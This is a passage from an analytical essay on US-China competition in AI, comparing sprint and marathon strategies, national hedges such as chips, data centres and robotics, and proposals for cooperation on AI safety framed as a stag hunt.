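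The camps differ in how much they can hedge. Sprinters could share the cost of data centres with allies, but this might give Chinese companies access to the chips. Marathoners could invest in quantum computing in case AI disappoints, and prepare a site for a giant data centre in case it doesn't. Sceptics can do little except watch. Webster recommends the marathon for now, because it lets Washington speed up or slow down later.

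That flexibility depends on recognising a sprint early. In the earlier World One example, a country that began with the spread plan and switched to the concentrated one after a year would reach superintelligence about seven months after its rival. If it switched after two years, it would be about 13 months behind. The real delay would probably be longer, since data centres and power stations take time to build. Webster acknowledges that AI's progress is hard to observe as it happens, which is a problem for his own camp too.

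The United States may not have to choose between a concentrated bet and a spread one. American companies are already betting their own money on rapid progress, so the government could invest for the long term by paying for adoption, factories and research that investors neglect. Together they would hedge the country's position, though both efforts would need electricity and engineers.

Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, give another reason to look beyond the frontier. They describe four contests that the United States should try to win: inventing the best AI, using it in national security, using it across the economy, and supplying the rest of the world with chips, data centres and standards. They say it should avoid a fifth, the "race to the bottom", because both countries lose if they neglect safety to go faster. Kahl and Mitre think the United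 States leads narrowly in invention and is in a far more precarious position in the other contests. They propose tax credits and grants to get AI and robots into factories.

Better models help armies and factories as well as laboratories, so a large enough lead in invention could decide the other contests. The slow approval of military AI shows that this may not happen automatically.

### How one side's hedge looks to the other

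China's strengths outside frontier AI have, if anything, made Washington more anxious about the race, even though a fallback should make the state that has it calmer, because losing the main race would hurt it less. Many Americans fear that if China is ahead at everything else, the United States can't risk losing the frontier. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has argued that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their lead over China. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer.

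Some of these fears rest on weak evidence. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and more power cannot make up for missing chips. Prominent researchers have returned to China, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. Qian concludes that Americans often mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements. This criticism is fair when applied to claims that China is about to overtake the United States at the AI frontier, but less convincing on robots, where China already leads.

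China's fast following looks like theft to American officials. The Korea Times reported that on 8 September three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models in "malicious" distillation campaigns. American laboratories had reason to close off their models, which in turn gives China more reason to rely on its own chips and research. American officials will see that as further evidence of a race.

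China's restraint at the frontier may not reassure Washington either. Sullivan and Feldman expect that China would start racing "overnight" if the United States reached superintelligence. China's laboratories and engineers therefore give it the option to race, and a cautious American planner has to prepare for China to use it. Similarly, a trailing state that picks a different path for its own benefit, as in the earlier two-rival example, can look as if it is trying to get round its rival's defences.

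Graylin hopes to escape this pattern by treating the contest as a "stag hunt". Two hunters who cooperate can catch a stag that feeds both for a month, while either can catch a hare alone and eat for a week. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing, so hunting it makes sense only if the other hunter is more than about 25% likely to help. Graylin thinks the United States is chasing the stag, superintelligence, alone while China collects hares.

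The stag hunt comparison fits safety better than capability. An American laboratory doesn't need China's help to build a more powerful model, so it may well succeed alone. But neither country can prevent accidents or misuse everywhere by itself, and both do better if they cooperate.

Better hospital software, basic research and defences against cyberattacks are less likely than other hedges to alarm a rival, because they make a country more secure without giving it much new power to attack. Drones, chips and offensive cyber tools are more alarming because, from outside, a fallback can look the same as preparation for war. For now the most visible hedges on both sides are of this kind, so they probably intensify the rivalry more than they calm it. Kahl and Mitre suggest that the two countries start by sharing information about AI accidents and safety practices, which would do little to reduce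 either country's lead.
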